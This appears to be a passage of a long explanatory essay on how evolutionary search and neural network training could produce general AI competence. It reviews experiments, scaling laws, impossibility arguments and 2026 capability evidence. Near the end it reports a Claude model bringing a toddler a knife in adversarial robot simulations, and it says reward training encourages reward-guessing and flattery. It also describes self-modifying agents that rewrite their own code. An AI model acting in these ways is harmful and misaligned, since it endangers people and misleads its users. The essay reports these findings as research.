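4. Cut some pairs of parents and join the pieces. Cutting 110100 and 001011 in the middle can produce 110011.
5. Give every symbol in the new strings a small chance of changing.
6. Return to step 2 with the new strings, and stop when one is good enough or the scores no longer improve.

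Stuy and Weddington used this method to evolve small neural networks that searched for food in a simulated world with barriers. They compared two kinds of genetic code. One listed every connection in a table, and the other contained rules for growing the network, written in a notation biologists devised to describe plant growth. After 1,000 generations, the best networks grown from rules collected 3,802 pieces of food on average, against 1,388 for those built from tables. In an unfamiliar maze, the averages were 2,455 and 422. The same search can therefore produce much better results when the genetic code suits the problem, and choosing such a code is one way engineers might reduce the computation needed.

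### Why gradient descent is usually cheaper

An evolutionary algorithm gets a single score from each candidate it tests, while gradient descent gets a slope for every parameter, which is 1,000 numbers for a network with 1,000 parameters. Computing the slopes takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the total is about the same as running the network three times.

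Suppose each of the 1,000 parameters is 1 below its best value and the error is the sum of the squared differences, so the error starts at 1,000. The slope for every parameter is −2. With a step size of 0.05, gradient descent raises each parameter by 0.1. Every difference shrinks to 0.9, and the error falls to 1,000 × 0.81 = 810.

Now suppose an evolutionary search makes copies of the same network and randomly moves every parameter up or down by 0.1. An upward move leaves a squared difference of 0.81, and a downward move leaves 1.21. A copy with 500 of each has an error of 1,010, slightly worse than its parent. A copy needs more than 525 upward moves to have a lower error than its parent, and only about one in 19 has that many. The best of 100 copies will typically have about 540, for an error of 994.

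The search has therefore run the network 100 times to lower the error by 6, while gradient descent lowered it by 190 with about as much computation as three runs. The chance that any one copy moves all 1,000 parameters in the right direction is about 1 in 10³⁰¹. The gap between the two methods is even wider for larger networks.

Gradient descent works only if small changes in the parameters cause small, computable changes in the error. Adding a line to a program or a leg to a robot is a discrete change, so it has no gradient. Reinforcement learning can estimate gradients from rewards, but these estimates are noisy. Evolutionary search needs only a score for each candidate, and it can test many candidates at once on separate machines.

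### Evolution strategies on large language models

Evolution strategies are a type of evolutionary search that makes better use of each score. They create variants of a network by adding random noise to its parameters, then combine what they learn from all the variants into a single update:

new θ = old θ + α × (1/N) × Σ Zₙ × εₙ

Here θ (theta) is the set of parameters, N is the number of variants and α (alpha) is the step size. The noise added to variant n is εₙ (epsilon), and Zₙ is how far that variant's score was above or below the average, in standard deviations. The update moves the parameters towards the noise of variants that scored above average and away from the noise of those that scored below. In the example with 1,000 parameters, combining 100 variants in this way and taking a well-chosen step would cut the error to about 910, compared with 994 for keeping the best variant. Gradient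 descent with its best step size would reach zero.

Until recently, researchers had applied this method directly only to networks with up to a few million parameters, often with 10,000 or more variants per round. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used it to fine-tune all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion parameters, and needed only 30 variants per round. The task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 100, 50, 6 and 3, it can reach 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

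The evolutionary method outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models they tested. One model with 3 billion parameters went from 10.0% to 60.5% accuracy, while the best reinforcement learning result was 32.5%. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 8.1% to 61.2%, compared with 51.3% for reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every evolutionary run but tuned the reinforcement learning runs separately for each model, so the comparison does not seem biased towards evolution.

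Surprisingly, 30 scores per round were enough to guide changes to billions of parameters. Pretraining had probably already given the model most of the ability it needed, so many different small changes could improve its performance on the puzzle. These results make evolution strategies a serious alternative to reinforcement learning for the last stage of training, but they provide little evidence that evolution could create a capable language model from random parameters.

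Evolution strategies also suit some goals that are awkward for gradient descent. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) used them to improve a model's ability to recognize what it knows. The score compares the model's direct answer to a question with its separate answer about whether it knows, while standard gradient training works on individual examples.

### Digital organisms and open-ended search

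Artificial life researchers have tried to evolve complex behaviour from simple beginnings. In the early 1990s, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a virtual computer populated by small programs that copied themselves. He wrote a single ancestor 80 instructions long and gave it no task. Its descendants competed for memory and processor time, and random errors introduced variation among them. Parasites soon evolved. Some were only 45 instructions long, because they had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. Some hosts then became resistant, and other programs evolved ways to exploit the parasites.

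Avida, a similar system from the 1990s, can also reward programs for solving problems. In a 2003 experiment, the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues gave programs extra processor time for performing logical operations. The hardest was to compare two strings of bits and report where they matched, and 23 of 50 populations evolved the ability to do it. When the researchers rewarded only this operation, none of 50 populations evolved it, because blind variation needed the simpler operations as intermediate steps.

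POET, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Kenneth Stanley introduced in 2019, evolved problems together with their solutions. It paired simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses. The system changed the courses at random, kept new ones that were neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers, and improved each walker with an evolution strategy. It also tried walkers on each other's courses and replaced a course's walker when another did better. One walker on flat ground had settled into a crouch. POET moved a copy of it to a course with stumps, where it learned to stand up to clear them. Back on flat ground, the copy outperformed the original. POET solved courses that the same evolution strategy could not solve when applied to them directly.

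In the same year, Clune proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would search for general intelligence by automating three jobs that researchers usually do by hand: designing networks, designing their learning procedures, and creating environments for them to learn in. POET was an early attempt at the third. Clune argued that this approach might reach general intelligence sooner than assembling it from hand-designed parts.

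So far, though, systems of this kind have tended to stop producing anything importantly new, partly because they lose variety. Stuy and Weddington describe how a few early candidates that score far above the rest can take over the population, eliminating genes that would have been needed for something better. More mutation restores variety, but too much destroys useful features as fast as selection can accumulate them.

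Another cause is that the environment runs out of challenges. Programs in Tierra could gain little except by copying themselves better or exploiting one another, Avida offered a fixed list of operations, and POET built its courses from a few types of obstacle. Making the environment change forever is easy, but most of the changes will be pointless. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) write in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a central difficulty of this research is finding, among a vast number of possibilities, things that people would consistently consider interesting. This affects how much computation repeating evolution would take, because simple worlds that need little computation may be inadequate, and nobody knows how much richer they would have to be.

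### Language models as a source of variation

Random changes to a computer program usually break it. A language model trained on human code can suggest sensible changes, so researchers have started using language models in place of random mutation.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known example. A user describes the problem and supplies a starting program and a way to score solutions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system then keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to modify some of the better ones, and scores the results automatically. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how the system can also maintain variety, by dividing the programs into separate populations or by preserving good programs of different lengths and complexity.

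AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. Other researchers have used it to prove new results about how hard it is to approximate solutions to the travelling salesman problem. Similar tools are now widely available. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

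These systems still depend on people to define success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months adjusting their experiments because they discovered important constraints only when they saw what the system produced.

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to the software of an AI agent. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change on programming tasks instead. They began with one simple agent, consisting of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each round works as follows:

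1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores raise an agent's chances and having many offspring lowers them, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent and puts it in the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

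After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents had better editing tools and better ways to manage long inputs, and some reviewed their own proposed solutions. Versions of the system that built only on the latest agent, or that had the original agent make all the changes, did worse. The archive therefore helped much as the simpler operations did in Avida, by preserving steps that became useful later.

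However, the experiment evolved only the code around a fixed language model, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all the self-modification. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were also fixed.

Later systems have relaxed or improved some of this. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, a 2026 system, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, since a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience. All three systems build on language models already trained by gradient descent.

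### Prospects for an evolved mind

A mind that evolved in an artificial world without human data would have less reason to resemble people than almost any other kind of AI. It would share no ancestry, body or language with humans, and its motives would depend on what its environment rewarded.

No such system has shown general competence. The programs in Tierra and Avida never did anything outside their small worlds, and POET's walkers only walked. The networks that Stuy and Weddington evolved in 2026 can navigate an unfamiliar maze, but only to look for food. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are far more capable, but most of their ability comes from language models trained on human writing and code. Selection can lead them to solutions that no person has thought of, but they are weak evidence about the kind of mind that evolution would produce without people.

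Training with gradient descent has also taken much less computation than repeating evolution is estimated to need. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread, adds that this figure includes reinforcement learning, but that the largest Claude models may have used more. The lowest estimated total for repeating evolution is about 3 × 10¹⁵ times 10²⁶ FLOP.

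That comparison is somewhat unfair to evolution, because language models learn from text written by people who had already evolved and built up a culture. An evolutionary search without human data would have to develop much of the knowledge in that text. Unless someone makes evolutionary search far more efficient, it is more likely to be useful for improving trained models than for creating a general mind from scratch.

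## How neural network training produces general competence, and the arguments that it cannot

Pretraining optimizes a language model only to predict the next token of human text, and it is not obvious why that should produce anything more general than fluent writing.

### Why predicting text can require general abilities

Pretraining reduces a measure of error called the prediction loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t from 1 to T

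- T is the number of tokens in the text.
- xₜ is the token that actually appears at position t.
- p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gave that token after reading all the earlier ones.
- ln is the natural logarithm. It is 0 for a probability of 1 and negative for anything smaller, so the minus sign makes the loss positive.

A token that the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 1% adds 4.6. Consider a made-up passage that breaks off before its last word:

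> Ana tripped while carrying twelve glasses, and five of them landed on the stone floor. She put the ones she could still use on the shelf. When her boss asked how many were there, she told him the truth and said

The next word is probably "seven". Predicting it requires knowing that glass breaks on stone and subtracting five from twelve. If the passage instead ended "she was afraid to admit what had happened, so she said", the most likely word would be "twelve", because Ana would be hiding the accident.

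A model that only tracks which words tend to occur together could learn that a number comes next, but would have to spread its probability over many numbers. If it gives the right one 5%, the loss on that token is 3.0. A model that works out the situation and gives the right number 90% has a loss of 0.1. Memorising passages would not help much, because the story has too many possible variations. Gradient descent therefore favours changes that improve arithmetic, physical reasoning or reasoning about other people, whenever they improve prediction. Human writing covers so many subjects that a wide range of abilities can lower the loss.

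This does not guarantee that training will produce those abilities. Early in training, learning spelling, grammar and common phrases reduces prediction error much more than they do, and a network may be too small, or its data too limited, to learn the rest.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining teaches a model to predict human text, including its mistakes. If most people who write about a puzzle get it wrong, the wrong answer is the best prediction. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for being right, on tasks where a program can check the result, for example by comparing an answer with a known solution or running code against tests.

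In a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times. Each correct answer earns a reward of 1 and each wrong answer earns 0. Suppose the model gets two of eight attempts right. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above average and the others are 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the others less probable, in proportion to these differences. Over many problems, habits that tend to lead to correct answers, such as checking a step or abandoning an approach that is not working, become more common. Nobody has to write out the solutions, so the model can find methods that do not appear in its training text.

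If all eight attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing. Avida's populations had a similar problem when only the hardest operation earned a reward. This is less of an obstacle for language models because pretraining on many worked solutions usually enables them to get some problems right from the start.

The method also needs a reliable way to check answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training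 on checkable tasks seems to improve judgement less than it improves coding.

### What scaling laws predict

The loss that pretraining reaches is surprisingly predictable. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted this formula to the results:

L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

- N is the number of parameters, and A ÷ N^α is the extra loss that comes from having a finite network.
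- D is the number of tokens in the training data, and B ÷ D^β is the extra loss that comes from having finite data.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, because even a perfect predictor cannot know exactly what someone will write next.
- A, B, α (alpha) and β (beta) are constants estimated from the experiments.

Their estimates were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, which gives a total loss of about 1.94. An average loss of 1.94 per token equals the uncertainty of a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. Making both the network and the data ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computation and lowers the loss to 1.81, equivalent to a choice among about six.

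These estimates of the constants are uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reanalysed the data in 2024 and put E at about 1.82, with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. The values also depend on the text and how it is divided into tokens.

The law predicts the average loss over all tokens, so it is a poor guide to particular abilities. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model improves from giving the right answer a probability of 10% to giving it 90%. The model is now much better at arithmetic, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.0002.

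Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2023 that whether an ability appears suddenly can also depend on how researchers measure it. If a correct answer requires ten tokens in a row to be right, a model that gets each token right half the time will solve only about 0.1% of problems. At 90% accuracy per token, it will solve about 35%. Steady improvement on single tokens can therefore look like a sudden leap on whole problems.

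The formula covers only pretraining, so it does not predict what reinforcement learning will add. It also does not give a loss at which a model becomes generally competent.

### A proof that human-like behaviour cannot be learned

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious argument against machine learning as a route to human-like intelligence in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that reproduces it could exist, but they claim that no learning method could find one in a realistic amount of time.

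They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future, and has perfect data. The data consist of situations paired with things people might do in them. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program no longer than some limit K that satisfies this condition:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits.
- A(s) is the behaviour that the program produces in that situation.
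- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains those that a person might show in situation s.
- |Bₛ| ÷ |B| is the chance that a random behaviour would be human-like.
- ε(n) (epsilon) is the margin by which the program has to beat chance. It can shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly.

This is a very low standard. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeds 2% of the time might be good enough. Dr. Ingenia only needs a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

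A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The Ingenia Theorem states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof uses an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable under standard assumptions:

1. Someone supplies examples of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1. They promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to tell which is true.
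2. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists. Feed it these examples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat the process several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, a perfect predictor exists. If it does not, there is very probably none.
5. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist.

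Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys", whose resemblance to people disappears under rigorous testing. They extend the conclusion to large parts of human thought, such as language and reasoning. They also argue that building the parts separately would not avoid the problem, because combining them would be intractable too.

### Whether the theorem covers real training

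The weak point is the second step, which gives the learning method examples that may have nothing to do with human behaviour. This is the central objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024). The proof requires a method that works on any source of examples that a computer can sample efficiently, but Dr. Ingenia only needs one that works on examples of human behaviour.

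Human behaviour and natural images have structure that a learning method could exploit. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and natural images have regularities that random pixels lack. The same method could still fail on sources designed to be impossible to learn from, such as the output of a cryptographic function.

Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would apply to image recognition. The mathematics stays the same if "human-like intelligence" is replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a standard collection of photographs, yet neural networks learned that task in 2012. The proof would even apply to learning whether an image is brighter than a certain threshold, which is trivial. A class of problems can be intractable in general even if some problems in it are easy.

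He also considers whether the proof could be repaired, perhaps by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody could learn to predict from examples. But people have limited working memory and often need pen and paper. If the data included their written steps, the learning problem might become much easier. A repaired proof would also have to define "human-like" precisely and account for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning method better at some problems than others.

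Guerzhoy's objection succeeds. The theorem shows that no method can learn efficiently from every possible source, and computer scientists already knew that some efficiently computable functions cannot be learned efficiently. The theorem does not show that human behaviour is one of the sources that cannot be learned. Children learn a great deal from examples of human behaviour, so some learner with the right starting structure can do it. Guerzhoy adds that he has not shown that machine learning will succeed.

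Direct evidence also counts against the claim that existing systems fail to beat chance by a useful margin. Writing the next word is a human behaviour, and a model with a loss of 1.94 predicts it far better than random choice among tens of thousands of tokens. Text is only part of what people do, but van Rooij and colleagues explicitly include language in their conclusion.

Even if the theorem were repaired, it would be more about human-likeness than general competence. A machine could fail to predict what a person would do in most situations and still prove theorems, write software and learn unfamiliar games.

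Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that human intelligence comes from complex systems that no mathematical model can capture. They also emphasise that people act in open-ended environments that are non-ergodic, which roughly means that even a very long record of the past does not reveal the probabilities of what will happen next.

Landgrebe and Smith reject two common replies. The first relies partly on universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range. These theorems do not show that training would find the right parameters, so they are weak evidence that training can produce general intelligence. The second relies on benchmark scores, which Landgrebe and Smith consider unreliable because test questions leak into training data, tests are badly made and developers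 optimise for them. This criticism applies to many benchmarks, but not to computer-checked proofs that solve previously unsolved problems.

They also seem to hold machines to too high a standard in their main argument. People cope with open-ended environments even though they cannot model them exactly, so it is unclear why a competent machine would need an exact model.

### No free lunch, and whether any intelligence is general

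The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others developed in the 1990s, set another limit on learning. They show that no learning algorithm is better than any other when performance is averaged equally over all possible problems.

For example, suppose there are four inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, which allows 16 possible sets of labels. A learner sees the first three labels and has to guess the fourth. Two of the 16 sets fit those three labels, one with 0 as the fourth label and one with 1. If all 16 sets are equally likely, any method of guessing has a 50% chance of being right, however sophisticated it is.

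The result depends on treating all 16 sets as equally likely, but real problems are not a random draw from all possible problems. Objects tend to persist, nearby points in an image tend to have similar colours, and causes that operated yesterday usually operate today. A learner whose inductive biases suit these regularities can do well on a huge range of real problems, though it will do badly on patternless problems, which rarely arise. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, whose design suits natural images. He also notes that our universe happens to be one in which learning from experience works.

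Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, went further on a podcast in December 2025, saying that general intelligence does not exist, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In his view, people are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves. For instance, they are bad at chess because they cannot remember enough positions to search the possible moves widely. He also dismissed predictions that artificial general intelligence would arrive within a year or two, and said that dividing the world into tokens for a language model would not produce it.

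Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that people had invented chess, as well as science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

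The argument about Turing machines is the weaker part of this reply, because a system that could eventually learn something might need longer than the age of the universe to do it. Van Rooij and colleagues rely on this gap between what is possible in principle and what is possible in practice. The achievements Hassabis lists are better evidence. Hunter-gatherers had no use for aircraft design, yet people with much the same brains learned to do it. LeCun is right that people are not equally good at everything, but general competence does not require them to be.

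The two men disagreed less about the systems of the time. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos in January 2026 that both doubted large language models were a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis considered existing systems "nowhere near" it.

### Data hunger and fixed weights

Language models need far more text than people do. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to an estimate from BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text. The 1.4 trillion tokens in the scaling example are roughly 10,000 times as much. One argument against general competence is that a system that needs so many examples must be relying on familiar patterns and will fail on problems that don't fit them.

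The comparison leaves out evolution's role in shaping the child's brain. Pretraining starts from random parameters, so it has to do some of the work that evolution did for people. Children also learn from sight, touch and their own actions. A system that learns inefficiently can still become competent if enough data exists, and reinforcement learning can generate new examples when a program can check the results.

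Scarce data matters more on unusual tasks. In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that coding agents worked well on standard code but kept misunderstanding a project he had written in an unusual way, because they remembered too many typical solutions. Models have improved greatly since then, but his explanation is still a plausible one for poor performance on rare problems.

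Karpathy also complained that models lacked continual learning: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." Training normally ends before release, and ordinary use does not change the parameters. A person who could never form new memories would struggle to learn a profession, however much they already knew.

A model can still learn temporarily from the text in its context, which can include examples, corrections and the results of its own actions. It can also write notes for later. OpenAI's harness, which helps manage the model's memory, greatly improved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. But a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and some skills are hard to put into notes. Developers can also resume training on new material, though this tends to damage existing skills unless they take precautions. Fixed weights are a serious practical limitation, but they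 do not make general competence impossible.

### Evidence of breadth in late 2026

METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this figure doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Most of the tasks involve software, so they measure persistence and complexity better than breadth.

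The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took account of uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the variation between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could become anything from about 12 to 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

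Humanity's Last Exam tests a wider range of subjects with expert-level questions. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When Phan and colleagues introduced the test in early 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. Anthropic also reports that its new models designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. These results are stronger evidence than exam scores that the models can go beyond what people already know, because exam questions have known answers.

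The clearest evidence of this kind comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results on open problems across most broad areas of the subject. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Three of the proofs have been withdrawn and 14 others needed repairs. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most did not come from searching for a single case that breaks a rule.

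On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, while working with the company's internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. These results show great depth in a field where answers are unusually easy to check, but they do not show equal ability in other fields.

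Controlling a robot is very different from writing text. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated robot that had 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised a task five times and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

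OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra made no mistakes when playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting parts onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a destination, and five practice runs were enough for some skills to carry over to new scenes. But across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

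*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) found a similar gap between describing a situation and acting in it. Five Claude models nearly always behaved safely when they read about everyday scenarios, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenarios. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use, but the results show that competence in text can fail to transfer to a physical setting.

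### Whether human-level intelligence has already arrived

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in early 2026 that language models already had human-level general intelligence. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they define general intelligence by breadth across many fields and depth within them. They do not require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either, and they do not require a human-like way of thinking, because the human brain is only one possible design.

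They arrange the evidence in three levels. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, and the second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. They consider both levels met. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they do not require because very few people achieve it. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people also have false memories and biases.

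*Turing cycles* (2026) considers the question itself a bigger problem than the answer. It responds that the argument treats "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as interchangeable. The distinction matters because a system could have broad competence in the sense Chen and colleagues describe and still fall short of a stricter definition, such as Hendrycks and colleagues'.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that performing well on benchmarks is not the same as being flexible in the real world. Developers can train models on material that closely resembles the tests, and small changes to a task can then make the models fail. They also describe a comparison in which models and people rated news sources similarly but reached their ratings in different ways. When the evidence was weak, people often withheld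 judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

Part of this criticism is about human-likeness rather than competence, because an unfamiliar method can still work, as it does in Millière and Rathkopf's adding network. But answering confidently when the evidence cannot settle the question is also a failure of competence, because it leads to bad decisions.

Some of the critics' other evidence is out of date. They wrote that models struggled with long tasks, and that the models' mathematical results were isolated proofs, often of obscure problems, that recombined known techniques. Models now complete some software tasks that take skilled people more than a day, and they have solved dozens of the most-discussed problems in mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes that OpenAI's 372 papers contain clever new ideas that mathematicians could use in other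 work.

The objection about flexibility is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence does not require motor ability, citing Stephen Hawking, so they would give little weight to the laundry and the dishwasher. But their argument does not cover a model that misunderstands the room its robot is in, or one that designs evaluations that no METR researcher finds useful. Training has produced systems with general competence in much of the work that people do with text, code and mathematics. Whether these systems count as human-level depends mainly on how much weight a definition gives to lasting memory, judgement and dealing with the physical world.

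## What pushes trained systems away from human ways of thinking

A system can be generally competent and still get its results in ways no person would. People who expect this of AI often argue from the space of possible minds, an imaginary map where each point is a possible design and all human minds are close together.

### The space of possible minds

The philosopher Aaron Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, argued that no single line separates things with minds from things without. He thought researchers should instead explore the many combinations of mental abilities and the designs that produce them. According to Ball (2022), he wanted this work to draw on studies of animals as well as on AI. Shanahan's space of possible minds includes extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that anyone could build. Yampolskiy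 (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software and concludes that there are infinitely many.

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that humans occupy a "tiny little dot" in the space of possible minds, because members of a sexually reproducing species have to share nearly the same brain design. "Artificial intelligence" covers a vastly larger region, and he compares the term to a word for everything that is not a duck. He then considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion such specifications, a number roughly 300 billion digits long. A claim that all minds do something, or that none do, is false if even one of them is an exception.

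This is a good reason to distrust claims about all possible minds, but it does not show that trained systems will be unlike people. For one thing, different specifications can describe the same mind. Reordering the neurons in a 256-neuron layer of a network, along with their connections, does not change what the network does, and there are about 10⁵⁰⁷ possible orders.

Whether an AI resembles a human mind depends on the procedure used to build it, and nobody builds one by picking a specification at random. Suppose only one possible design in a trillion resembles a human mind. Random choice would almost never find such a design, but a procedure that accurately copied a human brain would produce one every time, even though the space of possible designs is the same size.

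Yudkowsky also suggests that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, whose cells both rely on a molecular machine called ATP synthase. One of his readers, Phil Goetz, agreed that the space of minds is very large but rejected this comparison. He pointed out that every English document contains the word "the", but that does not make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than like the literature of another country. Whether two systems are made of the same parts does not determine whether they behave alike. To find out how human-like a trained system is, researchers have to examine its methods, errors and motives.

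### How training differs from evolution and a human life

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI in *An Alien Mind* as "grown more than designed", meaning that a model comes mainly from repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. Researchers can work out some of the small mechanisms inside a model, much as neuroscientists do with brains, but they cannot fully describe how the whole system works.

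Brains also grow, so Pachocki's argument depends on models being grown by a different process. Because of that difference, he writes, people cannot assume that a model follows human principles by default or generalises from them as a person would. This claim is more cautious than saying that a model never does, and easier to defend.

In *The space of minds*, Karpathy (2025) considers the objective the most important difference between animal minds and language models. Evolution favoured animals that survived and reproduced in a dangerous world. In his view, this gave them drives for power, status and self-preservation, innate responses such as fear and disgust, and a lot of brainpower for dealing with one another. A language model gets most of its training signal from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for completing tasks, which encourages it to guess what will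 earn the reward. Companies also choose between versions by how much people use them, which encourages flattery.

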